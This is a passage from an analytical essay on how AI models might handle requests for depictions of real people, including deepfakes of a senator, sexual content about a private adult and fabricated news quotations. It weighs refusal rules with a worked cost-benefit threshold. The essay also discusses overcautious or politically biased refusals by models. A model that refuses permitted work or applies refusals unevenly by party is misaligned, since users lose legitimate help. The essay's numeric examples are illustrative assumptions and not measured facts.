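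| Senator: unlabelled image | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Depends | Disagree, 4–2 |
| Senator: unlabelled video | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Depends | Disagree, 4–2 |
| Private adult: news-style text | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Disagree, 4–3 |
| Private adult: marked story | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Disagree, 3–4 |
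| Private adult: caricature | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Disagree, 4–3 |
| Private adult: labelled photorealistic image | Refuse | Refuse | Depends | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Depends | No clear conflict, 5–0 |
| Private adult: unlabelled image | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Depends | No clear conflict, 6–0 |
| Private adult: unlabelled video | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Depends | No clear conflict, 6–0 |

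The rules conflict in nine of the twelve cases. The number of rules that give the same result doesn't show whether that result is right, since a bad rule is no better when its result matches another rule's.

The columns for content and public role are identical because the private adult appears only in sexual scenes and the senator only in a bribe. The content rule would allow a fake photograph of the private adult stealing a neighbour's parcel, but the public role rule would block it. Blocking it seems right, since the person could lose their job over it. The results are reversed for a sexual caricature of the senator, which only the content rule would block. American law would probably protect the caricature, though a company could reasonably decline to draw it.

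### The labelled picture of the senator

A real advertisement was similar to this case. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes a 30-second video from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee. In it, an AI-generated version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". The real Schumer had said this about the government shutdown to a news site, which published the quote only as text. A small, transparent mark in one corner of the video read "AI GENERATED".

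The committee defended the video by saying that the words were Schumer's own. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have printed the quotation over a picture of Schumer. He also thought the disclosure wasn't clear enough for people scrolling through social media. Flattery and Miller reach a similar judgment about a company's synthetic recording of a speech that John F. Kennedy was assassinated before he could give. They consider the recording partly dishonest because Kennedy wrote the words but never spoke them.

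The labelled picture of the bribe is harder to defend than Schumer's advertisement in one respect, because nothing in it is true. A clear label would help, but Clark and Lewandowsky found that even a prominent warning removed only part of a deepfake's effect, and a caption in a corner is much easier to miss.

The best reason to allow the picture is that it criticises a powerful official, and photorealism is sometimes part of the joke. *South Park*'s naked president would be less funny as a line drawing. But in a picture of a senator pocketing an envelope, photorealism mostly makes the accusation look proven. A model can usually tell from the request which kind of picture the user wants. It could make the first kind, and for the second it could offer a drawing or suggest a visibly absurd detail that nobody could crop out. This would sometimes frustrate deadpan satirists, who want the scene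 to look plausible, but a company may not be able to serve them without also serving people who want to deceive.

### The sexual story about a private adult

The rules on medium, realism, deception and added expression all permit this story if readers know it is fiction, but the rules on content, consent and public role forbid it. The case for writing it is that American law tolerates written fantasies and that the story resembles a private daydream. But the model cannot keep the story private, and the *Esra* scale also counts against a story that names someone and then describes sex.

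The strongest consideration may be that the user loses little by changing the name. Someone who wants an erotic story can have nearly the same one about an invented character. Insisting on the real name, employer and street is some evidence about the purpose of the request, although some people will insist for innocent reasons. Changing only the name may not be enough, since a reader can recognise someone from their job and family.

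The content rule needs the word "invented" because a survivor of sexual assault may want help writing about what a named person did. A model that refused every sexual passage about a real person would deny them that help. The model can't check whether the account is true, but a request for help describing one's own experience usually looks different from a request for erotica about a neighbour, and helping survivors is worth the risk of some mistakes.

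### The invented quotation

Only the deception and consent rules require refusing to write the fake news report about the senator. The other rules allow it, even though a text of this kind misled people about as often as a deepfake did in the 2020 experiment with invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren.

The request itself can contain several warning signs, such as a dateline, a real newspaper's name, a confession in quotation marks and the absence of any joke. None of them proves bad intent, because a novelist may need a newspaper clipping for a thriller, or a teacher may want a false report for a lesson on checking sources. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, allows synthetic examples for media literacy training if the educational context is clear.

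The main argument for writing the report is that a refusal prevents very little, since anyone can type a false quotation in a minute. The argument is weaker for 40 versions, each with the right local details for a different town. It is also a weak reason to use the senator's real name. The teacher's lesson and the novelist's clipping both work with an invented senator, and a satirist can have the real senator confess to something impossible. Someone training staff to respond to a fake about their own employer probably has the best claim to the exact text, but even they could put the word "exercise" inside the quotation.

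### A threshold for refusal

Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, because a model's way of responding is more like a policy than an individual choice. Let p be the share of requests that lead to misuse, H the harm from one misuse and V the value of one legitimate use. The model should refuse if

p × H > (1 − p) × V

When a depiction does harm by making people believe it, the harm H depends on how convincing it is as evidence. A simple model is H = b × D, where b is the share of viewers who come to believe the depiction and D is the harm if all of them believed it.

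Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 1,000 users will present the senator's bribe as real, that D is 300 units, and that each of the other 990 users gets one unit of value.

| Form | Viewers who believe it | Harm from 10 misuses | Value of 990 legitimate uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 1% | 30 | 990 | Allow |
| Story marked as fiction | 2% | 60 | 990 | Allow |
| News-style text | 30% | 900 | 990 | Allow |
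| Unlabelled photorealistic image | 40% | 1,200 | 990 | Refuse |

The gap between 30% and 40% is about as large as the increase in belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found for video over transcripts. Here the gap decides the outcome, but only narrowly. The model should refuse the picture once there are nine misusers, and with 11 it should refuse the text too, because the text would do 990 units of harm against 989 units of value.

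Text would also cross the threshold if readers believed it as often as viewers believed the picture, or if fewer people had a good use for it. People have fewer honest reasons to want a fake confession in the style of a news report than to want a picture of a senator. If each legitimate use of the text were worth half a unit, the total would be 495, below the 900 units of harm.

But a fake quotation is easy to write without AI, which weakens the case for refusing. If half the misusers would have typed one themselves, refusing prevents only 450 units of harm, which puts the text well below the original threshold. The same adjustment applies to pictures to the extent that misusers can easily find another generator.

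A label has limited benefit because the people most likely to misuse the picture can remove it. Suppose half of them do, and the label halves belief in the remaining copies. The harm then falls from 1,200 to 900, just low enough to allow the picture. This estimate leaves out honest users whose pictures later lose their labels.

V should count only what legitimate users lose when the model offers them something else. If a caricature gives them 70% of what they wanted, each loses 0.3 units when the model refuses the photorealistic picture, and three misusers in 1,000 are enough to justify the refusal. The private adult's story can cross the threshold even if nobody believes it. Suppose each misuse does 20 units of harm through humiliation alone, and each legitimate user loses 0.1 units by having to use an invented name. Among 1,000 users, ten misusers would then do 200 units of harm, more than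 the 99 units the other 990 would lose in total.

Nobody has published reliable values for p, so a company can't just calculate its policy. The inequality also leaves out Kirkpatrick's bare wrongings, which by definition do no harm. If people have a right not to appear in sexual deepfakes, the enjoyment of 990 other users can't outweigh it.

### Combining the rules

One natural policy combines a strict limit on sexual content in every medium with a limit on photorealistic depictions of false events. A model following this policy declines all six depictions of the private adult and the three photorealistic depictions of the senator, but produces the senator's caricature, story and fake news report. *UniSAFE* takes a similar approach to political images. It bars images of public figures in "fabricated situations" but allows clearly fictional scenes with obvious disclaimers, so it might permit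 the labelled picture.

This combination doesn't cover fake news reports. Replacing the realism limit with the deception rule would cover them, but the model would then have to guess the audience for every picture. A third option is to keep the realism limit and add a narrow rule against text that presents invented quotations, letters or transcripts from a real person as genuine, unless the text itself makes the invention clear. The model can apply most of this rule by looking at the format. It could still write a news parody with an absurd confession, or a novel in which a character reads a made-up article.

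Two exceptions would make the third option less blunt. The realism limit could allow plainly impossible scenes, which would protect a good deal of visual satire. It could also allow realistic depictions of people who have given verified consent, as Sora did with its characters. These depictions would still need a label, because viewers could still mistake the scene for a real one. For this reason, Flattery argues in the Blog of the APA that consent often doesn't make a deepfake honest.

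A limit on sexual content that covers public figures as well as private people would block some crude political satire, such as the German pig cartoons. A company could make an exception for drawings that ridicule a politician and are clearly not meant to arouse. Applying that exception requires judgment, and some companies may prefer to block the cartoons.

### Blanket rules or case-by-case judgment

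OpenAI once used simple rules for images. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces an earlier policy in which OpenAI told users not to create images of public figures and banned uploads of all realistic faces, even the user's own. Because the upload ban applied even with consent, nobody could get around it by claiming to have consent. But the ban also stopped people from editing pictures of themselves, which wrongs no one.

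Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. The disadvantage is that nobody can foresee every situation, so a model that follows a rule rigidly will sometimes defeat the rule's purpose. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment, but they think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when flexibility would reward people for manipulating the model.

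They also worry that training a model to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions an emotional topic might lead it to see itself as the kind of entity that protects itself first. Training a model to refuse every joke about a politician could also make it overcautious about political subjects in general, though they don't discuss that example. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules.

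By Askell and Carlsmith's criteria, realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people suit a firm rule. The harm can be severe and hard to reverse, users have an obvious reason to lie about consent, and a ban on unverified requests would prevent little of value. Political satire is better left to judgment, because the same words or image can be valuable in one setting and deceptive in another.

Relying on a model's judgment carries a particular risk in politics, however. The model may refuse jokes about one party's senator more often than equivalent jokes about the other's, and each decision could look reasonable by itself. A blanket ban avoids this but also blocks all the satire. A company that relies on judgment could instead test for bias by changing only the politician's name and party in a large set of requests and comparing the refusal rates.

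Ren's results suggest that a refusal policy needs both rules and judgment. The assistants were much more reliable when the prompt stated the rule, and their remaining errors came from misjudging whether it applied to a particular picture. Explaining the rule's purpose would probably help. An assistant told that a likeness rule exists to protect the person shown has less reason to treat AI-generated pictures as exempt.

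### Responses short of refusal

When a user asks for a photorealistic image of the senator taking a bribe, the most useful alternative is often the same accusation in another style, such as a woodcut, a puppet or a newspaper cartoon. If the senator's words are genuine, the quotation can be printed over a picture, as Farid suggested to the makers of the Schumer advertisement. Changing the style protects the private adult less, because a sexual cartoon of a recognisable person can still humiliate them.

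Changing the name works well for stories about private people and for training exercises. It works badly for political satire, which is about a particular person, and it would be useless to someone writing a serious novel about a real president. If a user wants a story about a colleague for a leaving party, the model can keep the name and leave out any sexual content.

A label is most useful when it is hard to remove. The model could put the words "AI satire" on the envelope in the senator's hand, where cropping them would ruin the picture, or have a newsreader in the story report something impossible. Invisible watermarks are less dependable. According to EBU Spotlight, OpenAI's tool for checking them covers still images and audio but not video, and heavy compression or tampering can make it fail. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings that deepfakes exist, because these also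 make people doubt real footage. A company should therefore label the particular item.

Warnings on text may work better when combined with other measures. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that generative AI can make mistakes did not, by itself, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. The warning did make a later correction more effective, and the warning and correction together removed the article's influence. But someone has to notice an article before it can be corrected, which is more likely when the article is about a senator than when it is about a private adult.

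The model can also ask a question before deciding. In Ren's tests, when permission was not on record or was only claimed verbally, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 cases, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly blocked the request. Both responses prevented the use, but an honest user could learn what to do next only from the request for verification. Asking doesn't help if the model accepts any answer. If a user requests a sexual picture of a private adult, "she said it's fine" should not change the decision. But asking where a satirical cartoon will appear could help the model choose a suitable style.

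Whichever alternative it uses, the model should tell the user what it changed. Someone who asks for a picture of a real senator and receives one of a vaguely similar stranger may not notice the substitution, and by publishing the picture could accuse an unrelated person who happens to have that face.
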